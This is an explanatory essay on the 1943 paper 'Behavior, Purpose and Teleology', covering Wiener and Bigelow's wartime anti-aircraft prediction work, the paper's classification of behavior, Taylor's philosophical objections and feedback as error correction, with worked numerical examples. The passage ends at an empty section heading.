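# "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) by Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow: its argument and wartime origins

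## What wartime and medical research led to the paper?

Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow published the seven-page essay *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* in the January 1943 issue of *Philosophy of Science*. They classified the behavior of animals and machines under one scheme and redefined teleology, the old practice of explaining things by the ends they serve. On their definition, an animal or machine behaves teleologically when its remaining distance from a goal controls what it does next. The essay became a founding text of cybernetics, Wiener's later name for the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

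Rosenblueth was a Mexican physiologist at Harvard Medical School, and Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Bigelow, the youngest, was an electrical engineer. He graduated from MIT in 1936 and worked for Sperry Gyroscope and IBM before Wiener hired him, according to *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, Mindell's (1996) history of control engineering from 1916 to 1945.

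The three cited nobody in the essay and did not mention anti-aircraft guns, which had occupied Wiener and Bigelow for the previous two years. Any account of how they came to write it has to rely on Wiener's wartime reports, the diaries and letters of the officials and engineers around him, and his postwar recollections.

### Feedback and servomechanisms

A device has feedback when part of its output returns to it as input. The feedback is positive if the returning signal adds to the incoming one, as in some electrical amplifiers. In negative feedback, the device uses the error, which is the difference between its present state and the goal, to adjust its output so that the error shrinks. A thermostat does this when it switches the heating on in a cold room and off again at the chosen temperature.

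A servomechanism is a machine that corrects its own output by negative feedback. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) gave the example of a ship's steering engine. Turning the wheel opens steam valves, the steam moves the tiller, and the tiller closes the valves as it reaches the angle set by the wheel. If friction holds the tiller back, the valves stay open and more steam pushes on it, so the rudder reaches the right angle more or less regardless of the load.

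A steering engine that reacts too late or too strongly can drive the rudder past its intended position. The correction then drives it too far the other way, and the swings can grow until the steering breaks down. Engineers call this hunting, and Wiener encountered a version of it in his own wartime apparatus.

### Aiming at a place the plane has not reached

A shell from a heavy anti-aircraft gun took about 20 seconds to reach a high-flying bomber, so a gunner who aimed at the plane's current position would miss. An anti-aircraft predictor is a device that estimates where the plane will be when the shell arrives.

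The simplest estimate assumes that the plane keeps its speed and direction. Take its position now and its position 10 seconds ago. The difference is the distance it covers in 10 seconds, and in 20 seconds it will cover twice as much:

future = present + 2 × (present − past) = 3 × present − 2 × past

If a plane was 1,000 yards along its course 10 seconds ago and is 2,000 yards along it now, it should be at 3 × 2,000 − 2 × 1,000 = 4,000 yards when the shell arrives 20 seconds from now. Engineers called this a memory-point method because the apparatus stores one past position and extends a line from it through the present one.

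The formula also magnifies tracking errors. If the crew tracking the plane places it 10 yards too far forward now, after earlier placing it 10 yards too far back, the prediction is wrong by 30 + 20 = 50 yards. Wiener (1942), in *Statistical Method of Prediction in Fire Control*, told the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), the American agency that paid for his research, that tracking errors too small to spoil a shot at the plane's present position can still spoil a shot at its future one. Also, no pilot flies perfectly straight, even when trying to.

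### Wiener's statistical predictor

Wiener took up the problem in the autumn of 1940, through questions about servomechanism design, and his NDRC contract began that December. He first treated the plane's track as an electrical signal and looked for a circuit whose output ran a fixed time ahead of its input. No stable circuit can do this exactly, so he tried approximations on MIT's differential analyzer, a mechanical computer that Vannevar Bush had developed.

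On a straight course the closer approximations predicted very well, but when the plane turned from one straight leg onto another, they overshot enormously. Each stage that Wiener added to the circuit improved its performance on smooth curves, but the overshoot grew exponentially with the number of stages. This happened because a circuit that anticipates must exaggerate quick changes in its input, including corners in the flight path and jerks of the tracking crew's hands. Wiener concluded that accuracy and stability conflict and that the task was to find the best compromise between them.

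Wiener judged predictions by their mean square error, which is the square of the distance between the predicted and actual positions at each moment, averaged over the flight. This let him find the best prediction with the calculus of variations, the branch of mathematics that finds which curve or function makes a quantity as small as possible.

In the version he tested in December 1942, the prediction is a weighted sum of eleven positions, one for each second of the recent past:

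position in 20 seconds = w₀x₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w₁₀x₁₀

Here x₀ is the present position, x₁ the position one second ago, and so on. The memory-point rule is the special case in which w₀ is 3, w₁₀ is −2 and all the other weights are zero. Wiener instead calculated the weights from records of flight, using autocorrelation. The autocorrelation of a series of numbers at a lag of, say, five seconds is the average product of each number and the one five seconds later. It measures how useful the series is for predicting its own values five seconds ahead. Wiener computed it for the second-by-second changes in the plane's position, at many lags, and then solved a set of linear equations for the weights with the smallest mean square error. He also used the data to separate the plane's motion from tracking error, treating variations slower than about 13.5 seconds as flight and faster ones as error. The Russian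 mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had worked out an essentially similar theory slightly earlier, but Wiener learned of it only when his own was well under way.

Wiener saw two weaknesses in the method from the start. It works only if the statistics of one flight resemble those of the next, and the mean square error does not measure what matters to a gunner. A burst 100 yards from the plane is as useless as one a mile away, but squaring the errors gives the second about 310 times the weight of the first. Wiener kept the measure because he could find no way to handle the number of hits mathematically.

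### The moving light and the two flights

Before Wiener had good records of real flights, Bigelow built a machine to produce similar ones. Clockwork moved a spot of light across the wall of a room, and an operator tried to follow it with a second spot. The control was deliberately misleading, with a false feel to the hand, and it set the second spot's speed instead of its position. This was meant to make accurate tracking impossible, so that the operator's errors would settle into a steady statistical pattern. One recorder drew the resulting curve directly, and another drew it after it had passed through a circuit that Wiener and Bigelow had adjusted to the autocorrelation of earlier runs.

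According to Wiener, the circuit achieved a very significant degree of prediction. In July 1942 he and Bigelow demonstrated their predictor to the NDRC's specialists in fire control, the aiming of guns. George Stibitz, a Bell Laboratories engineer who tried it, recalled "the feeling of having my mind read". Warren Weaver, the mathematician who headed the section, wondered at the time whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle". Mindell places the experiment with the lights after a research tour that Wiener and Bigelow made late that summer. Wiener's report places it before the tour, and is the more reliable source on this point because he wrote it only months afterwards.

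On the tour, the two men visited proving grounds, arsenals and laboratories to learn how planes fly and how crews track them. At Camp Davis in North Carolina, the Army's Anti-Aircraft Artillery Board gave them the records of two flights, courses 303 and 304. Wiener then counted how often each method would have put a shell within 40 yards of the plane, which he treated as a hit. He did this twice, in a report of 1 December 1942 and in a letter to Weaver of 15 January 1943. The calculations differed, so the rows for the two dates are not results from a single experiment.

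| Calculation | Course | Hits, statistical method | Hits, 10-second memory point |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1942 | 303 | 43 | 41 |
| December 1942 | 304 | 48 | 53 |
| January 1943 | 303 | 23 | 22 |
| January 1943 | 304 | 49 | 55 |

In December Wiener took his weights from course 303 and applied them to both flights. The statistical method won narrowly on 303, the same data he had used to derive it, and he wrote that even this win hardly justified building new apparatus. Course 304 was the fairer test, and the simple rule won there. The statistical method had a slightly smaller mean square error on 304 but scored fewer hits, which supports his worry about that measure.

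For January he began with a memory-point method from Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories, which keeps one fixed point from the start of the run. He then corrected its sideways errors using statistics from both flights, and no longer limited himself to 10 seconds of the past. Bode's method alone scored 6 hits on course 303 and 35 on course 304, and the correction raised this to 23 and 49. But letting the memory point trail 10 seconds behind the plane did as well on the first course and better on the second, without any statistics.

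Wiener reported that his methods gave no practical improvement over the memory point, mostly because a plane has a considerable chance to change its pattern of flight in 20 seconds. He advised the services to concentrate on predictors that were quick to manufacture and simple to use. He acknowledged that two flights were thin evidence and said that a proper trial would need tens of recorded courses, probably hundreds, but he doubted that the benefit could arrive in time for the war. The NDRC ended the project in January 1943, the month "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" appeared.

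### Rosenblueth, Cannon and the patient who overshoots

Before the essay, Rosenblueth worked in the laboratory of Walter B. Cannon, the Harvard physiologist who coined the word homeostasis for the body's ability to keep its internal conditions steady. When blood sugar falls too low, for instance, nerves and glands cause the liver to release more sugar. Cannon described many such mechanisms in *The Wisdom of the Body* (1932), and he and Rosenblueth together studied how the involuntary nerves act chemically on the organs. Rosenblueth therefore knew a good deal about living systems that counteract disturbances before he wrote anything with an engineer. However, "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" never mentions homeostasis, and it deals mostly with movement toward something outside the body rather than with keeping a condition inside it constant.

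Rosenblueth and Wiener had already met at one of the monthly dinners Rosenblueth ran at Harvard Medical School, where someone read a paper on scientific method and the others criticized it. Manuel Sandoval Vallarta, a Mexican physicist at MIT and a former student of Wiener's, used to bring colleagues. As Wiener remembered it, he and Rosenblueth agreed long before they had a joint project that the most promising problems lay between the established sciences, and that solving them would take mathematicians who could criticize a physiological experiment and physiologists who could understand what a theorem meant for their work.

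The joint project grew out of a question about how people control their hands. Wiener and Bigelow had begun to think that voluntary movement depends on feedback. A person decides to pick up a pencil, not which muscles to contract, and could rarely name those muscles. The movement then proceeds so that the distance between hand and pencil keeps shrinking, and the nervous system needs continuous information about that distance. Doctors had seen this feedback fail in tabes dorsalis, a late form of syphilis. Patients lose the sense of where their limbs are and cannot pick up a pencil unless they watch what they are doing.

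A steering engine can fail from too much feedback as well as too little, so Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether there was a disease in which a patient who tries to pick up a pencil "overshoots the mark, and goes into an uncontrollable oscillation". Rosenblueth answered at once that there was one, called purpose tremor, which often accompanied injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull.

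Wiener published this story five years after the essay and presented it as a successful prediction, in which the engineers reasoned that the illness should exist and the physiologist confirmed it. The essay shows that the three had compared such patients with an overshooting machine by January 1943, but the claim that they predicted the illness depends on Wiener's memory of the order of events.

### How far the war explains the essay

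Wiener called the war the deciding factor in his collaboration with Rosenblueth. Peter Galison, a historian of science at Harvard, goes further in the best-known modern account and traces the whole cybernetic picture of human beings to the enemy pilot. In *The Ontology of the Enemy*, an interview with the editor Sina Najafi, he argues that Wiener treated pilot and plane together as a black box, described only by its inputs and outputs, because the gunner could not question the pilot or see inside the plane (Najafi and Galison 2003). In his account, Wiener then described the Allied gunner in the same way, and finally human intention in general.

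Some of this fits the wartime documents well. In his January letter Wiener admitted that he could not cleanly separate the long curve of a pilot trying to fly straight from the irregularities caused by bumpy air. The charted path combined the effects of pilot, machine and weather. In the same letter he described correcting a prediction by the error observed at the moment, which he called "a negative feed-back", the essay's central term.

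Other parts of Galison's account fit less well. He describes a predictor that starts each run with no data and learns the habits of one particular pilot, but the calculations of December and January carried statistics over from one flight to another or pooled them. There is also little sign of an enemy in this work. Wiener set aside deliberate evasion as too sharp to predict over a shell's flight, both of his courses came from runs at an American base, and the laboratory circuit anticipated the movements of someone in the same room.

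A stronger reason for doubt comes from Mindell, who notes that engineers were already describing their own side's operators as servomechanisms. In May 1941 Harold Hazen, an MIT engineer, wrote to Weaver that the NDRC should study "the dynamic characteristics of the human being as a servo". A year later E. B. Ferrell of Bell Laboratories analyzed a man tracking a plane as a negative feedback loop, in which the eye and brain detect the error, the muscles amplify the signal, and a handwheel and gears reduce the error. Both men reached a mechanical view of people without reference to an enemy pilot. Mindell adds that Wiener almost never cited the engineers who had developed feedback theory before him. It is unclear whether Hazen's or Ferrell's papers reached Wiener. His visits to laboratories that studied human operators cannot have given him the idea, because Rosenblueth had already presented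 the group's thinking at a meeting in New York in May 1942. The disappointing hit counts of the following winter also came too late to have prompted the essay.

Hazen and Ferrell wrote about a man at a handwheel, whereas "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" extends to amoebas and to cats that chase mice. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering grants that negative feedback was old in engineering, with steam-engine governors going back to the nineteenth century. He thinks the new step was how far Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow generalized it, and he sees Rosenblueth's thinking behind their decision to treat machines, animals and people alike. This seems the most plausible division of credit. Work on gunnery gave Wiener and Bigelow the problems of prediction and overshoot and a reason to study people as parts of a control system, but no reason to discuss animals. Rosenblueth was the only one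 of the three who worked on animals for a living.

Historians of science in Mexico have argued for giving Rosenblueth more credit, and they stress the Mexican circle around him. Much of their evidence concerns later years. Rosenblueth moved to Mexico City in 1944 to direct physiological research at the National Institute of Cardiology, and Wiener worked with him there the following year. In *José Gaos, Eduardo Nicol, and the criticism of cybernetics in Mexico*, Iglesias Granda and Sánchez Cuervo attribute Wiener's considerable presence in Mexican society to his friendship with Rosenblueth. The Mexican connection that mattered for the 1943 essay was Vallarta's earlier habit of taking his MIT colleagues to Rosenblueth's dinners.

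## How does the paper classify behavior?

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow first explain what an observer should look at. They then sort behavior with a series of yes-or-no tests, each applied only to behavior that passed the one before. They use the same tests for a thrown object, a torpedo and a cat.

### Studying an object from the outside

An observer using the behavioristic method records an object's output and works out how it depends on the input, leaving aside the object's inner workings. Output is any change the object produces in its surroundings, and input is any outside event that modifies the object. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow contrast this with the functional method, in which the observer mainly studies the object's own structure and properties, and its relations with the surroundings are incidental. The name is a little confusing, since "functional" usually suggests what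 a thing does rather than how it is built. A doctor who taps a knee and watches the leg kick is using the behavioristic method, while an anatomist who traces the nerves in the leg is using the functional one.

Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor already treated a moving plane in the first way. After its demonstration in July 1942, Stibitz noted that the predictor forecast what an organism would do by "studying the past behavior of the organism" and not its structure. Shortly before the demonstration, Wiener had written to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane that behaviorism was an established method in biology and psychology, but that he had nowhere seen an adequate analysis of "the intrinsic possibilities of types of behavior", which he now needed to design apparatus. The 1943 classification looks like his attempt to supply that analysis. Galison quotes both the note and the letter in a 1994 article,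 long passages of which appear on the annotation site Hypothesis (2022).

Psychologists such as B. F. Skinner had been studying the outward behavior of animals and people since before the war. According to Gaian Systems' *CCI 2.1. Organism and Artifact*, the essay's innovation was to extend this approach to machines, treating their behavior as a natural event like any other.

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow define behavior as any change of an object with respect to its surroundings. They admit that this definition is too broad to be useful without adjectives to narrow it, and the tests below supply those adjectives.

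| Starting class | Test | Behavior that passes | Behavior that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All behavior | The object itself supplies the energy of its output | Active: a torpedo under its own power | Passive: a thrown object, a soaring bird |
| Active | An observer may interpret it as directed to a goal | Purposeful: a target-seeking torpedo | Purposeless (random): a roulette wheel, a clock, random gunfire |
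| Purposeful | Signals from the goal modify the act during its course | Feedback (teleological): a machine that steers toward a moving light | Non-feedback (non-teleological): a frog's strike at a fly |
| Feedback | The object aims at the goal's extrapolated future position | Predictive: a cat chasing a mouse | Non-predictive: an amoeba, a bloodhound on a trail |

Predictive behavior then divides further into first, second and higher orders.

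### Where the energy comes from

An active object can use energy it received long ago and stored, as long as the present input does not drive the output directly. A wound clock counts as active because its spring keeps the hands moving after the person who wound it has left. A thrown object is passive because all its energy comes from the throw. The three also class a bird's soaring flight as passive, because the energy of the moving air, which the bird controls, stays outside its body throughout.

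Soaring birds are an awkward case for this scheme, which classes soaring as passive. Only active behavior can be purposeful, so a hawk soaring toward its prey does not qualify, and neither does a boat sailing to harbor. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow do not discuss such cases.

### What makes an act purposeful

Active behavior is purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed toward a goal. A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object reaches "a definite correlation in time ..." with another object or event.

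Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow deny that all machines are purposeful. Some people had argued that they are, presumably because people build machines for a reason. But the makers of a roulette wheel want it to have no goal. A clock serves a purpose for its owner and moves in an orderly way, but it does not move toward any particular final condition. A gun can serve a definite purpose, but someone can also fire it at random, so reaching a goal is not part of how the gun itself performs. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is different because finding the target is part of its own operation. The three call such machines intrinsically purposeful and say that engineers coined the word "servomechanism" specifically for them.

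Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow expected readers to find the words "may be interpreted" too vague, and they began their defense with voluntary action. Someone who lifts a glass of water chooses a purpose, not which muscles to use, as does the person reaching for a pencil in Wiener's account. They thought this explained why physiologists had made so little progress with voluntary movement, because an experimenter who stimulates the motor regions of the brain activates the output pathways without activating a purpose.

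This defense fits poorly with the behavioristic method, because a person's awareness of acting voluntarily is not an output, and nobody can look for it in a torpedo. The glass of water example shows at most that people have purposes, and it gives an observer no way to recognize a purpose in something else. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow come close to conceding this when they call their own definition "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but they keep the concept because they find it useful.

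### Signals during the act, or only before it

Purposeful behavior counts as feedback behavior if signals from the goal modify it while it is happening. When a frog strikes at a fly, or a snake at a frog, the movement is probably over before a nerve impulse could travel from the retina to the central nervous system and on to the muscles. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow class these strikes as purposeful behavior without feedback, along with the behavior of a machine that is set to hit a luminous object but cannot detect light. They consider continuous feedback more effective, particularly when the goal moves, although it can lead to overshooting.

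Just before giving these examples, however, they write that all purposeful behavior "may be considered to require negative feed-back". If feedback means correction during the act, then by this statement no behavior can belong to the frog's class.

The essay's next sentence may resolve this difficulty, because it requires signals from the goal only "at some time". The frog sees the fly before it strikes, and this sets the strike's direction. Galison reads the passage similarly, describing such acts as purposeful but without feedback "while the process is underway". The reading also fits part of the essay's definition of feedback, in which the margin of error "at a given time" controls the behavior. The distance from frog to fly when the strike begins is such a margin. Still, calling this feedback is a stretch, because no information about the strike's progress reaches the frog in time to correct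 it.

The machine that cannot detect light is harder to classify because it never receives a usable signal from its goal, before or during the act. Only the person who set it up knew where the light was. If that person's knowledge is enough to make the machine purposeful, then a gun should also be purposeful whenever a gunner aims it, but Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had just denied that guns are intrinsically purposeful.

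Under the "at some time" reading, therefore, the animals' behavior still counts as purposeful, but the machine's does not. The simplest repair is probably to say that purposeful behavior requires information about the goal, which may all arrive before the action, and that in feedback behavior this information keeps arriving during the action. The machine would then have to be classed with the gun as non-purposeful.

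### Aiming ahead

Feedback behavior is predictive if the object heads for where the goal will be. A cat chasing a running mouse runs toward a point further along the mouse's path rather than straight at its present position. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow saw no evidence that it extrapolates the path of a moving source. They add that both predictive and non-predictive servomechanisms are easy to find.

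A bloodhound on a trail does not predict either. Prediction requires information about time and at least one dimension of space. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow argue that the dog can judge only distance by smell, from the strength of the scent. Animals can locate things better by hearing and better still by sight, so those that hunt by ear or eye can predict more effectively. Prediction also requires interpretation, so a machine that anticipates a moving light needs both a photoelectric cell to detect the light and a structure that can interpret what the cell detects.

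Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow then grade prediction by how many paths the behaving object must foresee. The cat makes a first-order prediction because it foresees only the mouse's path. Throwing a stone at a moving target is second-order because the thrower must foresee the paths of the target and the stone. By the same count, an anti-aircraft predictor would be second-order, since it must predict the paths of a plane and a shell. Shooting with a sling or a bow and arrow is of higher order still. They do not say what else the slinger or archer must foresee, so it is hard to work out the order of a new example.

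The stone example also raises a problem for the classification itself. Predictive behavior is supposed to be a kind of feedback behavior, in which signals from the goal modify the act during its course. But a thrower can adjust to the target only until the stone leaves the hand, and the paper never explains where an act ends. If the act ends at release, the throw can count as feedback behavior. If it ends when the stone lands, the last part resembles the frog's strike.

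Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow think that the nervous system of a rat or a dog probably cannot make predictions of the third or fourth order. Humans may be capable of quite high orders, which they suggest might be one feature of the gap between humans and other high mammals. They offer no experimental support, and an explanation based on how the nervous system is organized belongs to the functional method anyway. The orders of prediction are better read as a proposal for research, and they say that the class of predictive behavior could help to systematize increasingly complex tests of organisms.

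### Organisms and machines

Rosenblueth and colleagues acknowledge that other schemes are possible. Each division, they write, arbitrarily picks out one interesting feature and leaves "an amorphous remainder". The criteria also differ in kind, since one concerns energy, another interpretation and another signals. They could instead have separated linear behavior, in which output is proportional to input, from non-linear behavior, or continuous from discontinuous. They preferred their own scheme because it draws attention to prediction and purpose, and because it covers both machines and living organisms.

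Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow found the same broad classes of behavior in machines and living organisms, and differences only in narrower classes. For example, no machine of the time could write a Sanskrit-Mandarin dictionary, and no known organism rolls on wheels. They also denied that engineers merely copy nature. People cannot emit electricity as electric fishes do, and no known animal generates short radio waves, but machines do both. They thought that whether scientists should always study organisms and machines by the same methods depends on whether either group has a unique quality, and they wrote that none had appeared "so far".

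A functional study shows large differences between organisms and machines. Organisms consist mainly of colloids and contain large, complex protein molecules, while machines are mostly metal and have simpler molecules. Electric current is usually a flow of electrons in machines and of ions in organisms.

Machines also get much of their flexibility from speed, while organisms get much of theirs from having many parts that work at the same time. Electrical equipment easily reached a million cycles per second in 1943, but the fastest nerve fibers carry only about a thousand impulses per second. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow compare a television receiver to a retina with a single cone that scans an image point by point, at about 20 million points a second. The human eye has about 6.5 million cones and 115 million rods.

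Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow wrote that an engineer who wanted to build a robot that behaved roughly like an animal would use metal parts and vacuum tubes instead of proteins. The robot could be faster and stronger than the animal, but its learning and memory would be "quite rudimentary". They remarked that "the ultimate model of a cat is of course another cat", and thought later engineers might copy a mammal's structure as well as its behavior.

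### Richard Taylor's objections

The essay attracted its most detailed criticism only after Wiener's *Cybernetics* had made the subject fashionable. Taylor (1950), then a young philosopher at Brown University, cited the attention paid to that book as a reason to examine the earlier essay in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*. Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied without Bigelow in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, in the October issue of *Philosophy of Science*, and Taylor's rejoinder was printed directly after their reply.

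One of Taylor's minor complaints was that if behavior is any change of an object with respect to its surroundings, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever something moves near it. That is true, but the object supplies no energy, so its behavior would not count as active. A more serious problem is that Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow never define "correlation", a word their definition of purpose depends on. Taylor took it to mean only that two things stand in some mutual relationship. On that reading, almost any process would count as purposeful, because its object ends up in some relationship to something.

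Taylor objected mainly to the phrase "may be interpreted" in the definition. In the counterexamples Galison summarizes, a clock runs for years and then breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve, a brick falls off a building and kills a passer-by, and someone fixes a lead weight to the rim of a roulette wheel. Each case ends in a definite condition that an observer could choose to call a goal, and Taylor asked what in the definition prevents this.

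He also imagined a missile that slides along a taut wire attached to its target. He thought it hardly differed from a guided missile in self-regulation, and concluded that "target-seeking missile" is a metaphor. In his view, the three were free to redefine purpose, just as someone could redefine the plus sign to mean multiplication, but the result would be "entirely correct, but scarcely significant".

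Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. According to Najafi and Galison, Rosenblueth and Wiener did not apologize for calling the crooked roulette wheel purposeful. But they classed it as a passive object, along with the magnetic compass, and classed guided missiles and anti-aircraft predictors as active.

In their 1950 reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener changed the scheme so that a passive object could have a purpose. In 1943 only active behavior could be purposeful, which excluded a roulette wheel, because it gets its energy from the croupier's hand, and probably a falling brick too. Taylor's rejoinder refers to "teleological purpose" as something that Rosenblueth and Wiener ascribed to certain active objects, which suggests that they now kept the word "teleological" for active cases. The change would let a soaring hawk count as purposeful,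 but it would also put the hawk in the same class as a weighted roulette wheel.

The clock is a better counterexample than the brick or the wheel. It runs on its own spring, so it is active, and it stops at a definite time in relation to another event. The 1943 definition of purpose doesn't clearly exclude it, but the test for feedback does. If someone moves the clock's hands forward an hour, nothing in the mechanism corrects for the change so that it still stops at midnight, whereas a target-seeking torpedo turns when the ship turns. Taylor's objection therefore succeeds against "purposeful" but not, in this case, against the narrower term "teleological". It also shows that the frog's strike falls in the same class as the clock's breakdown would, because both would be purposeful without feedback. Watching many strikes would separate the two, because frogs hit flies in many different positions,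 but the definition concerns the final condition of a single act.

Taylor's missile on a wire is a harder case, because it does follow a moving target. Rosenblueth and Wiener could have answered that the wire steers the missile, which only propels itself. But their own test concerns energy, and a taut wire can redirect a missile while supplying hardly any. Cases that a definition of purpose should exclude remained a problem after this exchange. Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, contrasts a woodpecker hunting for grubs, which is clearly goal-directed, with a pendulum returning to rest, which clearly is not. The 1943 scheme excludes a pendulum that someone has pushed, because the push supplied its energy. If a compass counts as purposeful under the 1950 reply, it is hard to see why the pendulum would not.

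According to Galison, Rosenblueth and Wiener apparently also held that the physics of bricks and clocks works equally well forward and backward in time, while a self-regulating system depends on its past, as the predictor depends on the plane's earlier course. Galison swaps these descriptions, but his example of the predictor makes sense only on this reading. The argument does not help much against Taylor's clock, because wear and friction also run in only one direction.

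Rosenblueth and Wiener's best example was a car that follows a man along a road to run him down. They asked what important difference it makes to an analysis of the car's behavior whether a human drives it or mechanical sense organs and controls guide it (quoted in *The Engineering of Purpose*, a chapter on the history of feedback devices). They said that whether machines are or can be like men was irrelevant to their scientific aims, and they argued that humans do not differ from machines as objects of scientific study.

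Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow are probably right as far as the man deciding which way to jump is concerned, and one analysis of the pursuit may work for both cars. That analysis would not be enough for a court deciding whether the driver is guilty of murder, because the court needs to know what the driver wanted and believed.

In his rejoinder, Taylor granted that the reply had "considerably clarified" the position and removed some of the difficulties. He accepted the rebuke that he had offered no account of his own, and now explained purpose by an agent's desire for something and belief about how to get it. Neither has to be conscious. A man whose chair collapses under him believed it would hold, even if he had not thought about the chair. In Galison's account, Taylor also protested that intention and desire are as real as more tangible acts, and that people should not give up such concepts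 just because scientists cannot use them in experiments.

He also questioned the thesis's novelty. The philosopher R. B. Perry had discussed a virtually identical one in 1917, and his examples included the thermostat and the steam-engine governor. This precedent reduces what the three can claim to have discovered, but it doesn't count against the thesis itself.

Taylor again asked how an observer can identify the goal of an inanimate process without bringing in human purposes. If a torpedo is guided by feedback, an observer can disturb it or move its target and see which condition it acts to restore, without asking what its designers wanted. This test does not work for purposeful behavior without feedback, so Taylor's objection still applies to that behavior.

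He also noted that people know their own purposes without having to watch their behavior. Rosenblueth and Wiener cannot easily dismiss this point, because "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" itself based the concept of purpose on the awareness of voluntary activity.

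## How does the paper turn teleology into error correction?

Rosenblueth and colleagues acknowledged that purpose and teleology were "rather discredited at present". They blamed teleology's poor reputation mainly on an old definition, which counted the end that a process serves as one of its causes. The cause would then come after its effect.

### Causes that come too late

One teleological explanation is that the body has kidneys in order to filter blood. As Garson explains in *Function and Teleology*, a kidney has to be in the body before it can filter anything, so the filtering seems to come too late to explain why the kidney is there. Philosophers call this the problem of backward causation, and they call an end that supposedly acts as a cause a final cause.

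Physicists after Newton explained events by what had happened before them. According to Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness*, the idea that a future state could influence the present seemed unscientific or even mystical to them. Teleology was also closely associated with vitalism, the belief that living things depend on a special force beyond ordinary physics and chemistry.

For human action, the problem has a well-known solution. Someone who exercises to stay healthy responds to a present thought of future health, together with other beliefs and desires, and not to the future health itself. Ernst von Glasersfeld similarly notes in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (1990) that people looking for their car keys rely on past experience, not on a future event. But this solution requires a mind, or at least something that can represent the future, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and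 Bigelow wanted an account that would also cover torpedoes and amoebas.

### Purpose without final causes

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow dropped final causes from teleology but kept purpose. They used "teleological" only for purposeful behavior controlled by its own error, meaning its distance from "the final state interpreted as the purpose".

Suppose a target-seeking torpedo is heading 10 degrees to the right of a ship. That current error makes the torpedo turn left. The explosion comes later, so it doesn't cause the turn. If the ship escapes, there is no explosion, but the explanation of each turn is the same.

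This also removes the supposed conflict between teleology and determinism, the view that earlier conditions and the laws of nature fix what happens next. A thermostat is as deterministic as a clock, but only the thermostat responds to the difference between its current state and a goal, the set temperature. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore contrasted teleology with non-teleology instead of with determinism. They added that both kinds of system are deterministic wherever determinism applies, a qualification perhaps meant to leave room for quantum physics.

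Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow went further and called purposefulness "quite independent of causality, initial or final". Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds this very odd and considers what they could have meant. They may have been contrasting a feedback loop with a linear chain of causes, but their claim covers all purposeful behavior, including a frog's strike, which has no such loop. They may also have meant that purpose is useful for describing behavior but does not explain it, as some biologists later held.

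Nahas prefers a third reading, in which causes belong to the essay's functional method of study and purpose belongs to its behavioristic one. The essay's last sentence supports this reading by connecting causality with "functional relationships" and teleology with behavior. So does Rosenblueth and Wiener's 1945 remark that different physical structures can produce the same output from the same input. An observer could then recognize a purpose without knowing which structure produces it.

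Even on this reading, the claim of independence is too strong. In the essay's own definition, error controls behavior and signals modify it, and both verbs describe causes. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow can defend only the claim that an observer may identify a goal before discovering the mechanism, and that the mechanism will contain only ordinary causes. Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, argues that linear causation does not apply to any control system with negative feedback. Each error in such a system does lead to a correction, and each correction to a new error, but every step follows the one before it, so nothing in the loop has to act backward in time.

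### A feedback loop in numbers

The essay contains no equations, and the examples below are illustrations that do not come from it. Suppose a machine measures its distance from a goal, moves toward the goal by k times that distance, and then repeats the process. Each new error depends on the last:

next error = error − k × error = (1 − k) × error

A negative error means that the machine has gone past the goal. Starting from an error of 10, different values of k give these results:

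| k | Successive errors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 | Approaches from one side |
| 1 | 10, 0, 0, 0 | Reaches the goal in one step |
| 1.5 | 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25 | Overshoots, then settles |
| 2 | 10, −10, 10, −10 | Swings forever |
| 2.2 | 10, −12, 14.4, −17.28 | Swings more and more widely |

The error shrinks whenever k is between 0 and 2, so the machine can overshoot and still reach the goal. At k = 1.5, it passes the goal at every step but ends up there. At k = 2.2, it moves in the right direction each time but more than twice as far as it should, so the error grows.

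Damping is whatever makes the swings die out. A designer could damp this machine by weakening its corrections. Halving k from 2.2 to 1.1 gives successive errors of 10, −1 and 0.1.

Rosenblueth and colleagues illustrated undamped feedback with a machine that chases a moving light. The machine overshoots, which exposes it to an even stronger stimulus to turn the other way. Its swings grow, like those of a hunting steering engine, until it misses the light. They explained that feedback without enough damping becomes positive "for certain frequencies of oscillation".

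The simple loop above does not quite show how this happens, because every correction in it points toward the goal. Real machines also take time to react. Suppose that k is 1.2 and that the machine always acts on the error from one step earlier:

next error = error − 1.2 × previous error

Without the delay, the errors would be 10, −2, 0.4 and so on. With the delay, and with the machine still at 10 when its first correction takes effect, they are 10, 10, −2, −14, −11.6, 5.2 and 19.12. At −2 the machine has already passed the goal, but it is acting on the old reading of 10, so it moves another 12 in the same direction. This correction adds to the error, as positive feedback does.

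A slow swing hardly changes during the delay, so an old reading is still roughly right. If the swing is fast enough to reverse within the delay, the correction pushes the wrong way. The same device can therefore reduce slow errors and amplify fast ones.

### The patient with the glass of water

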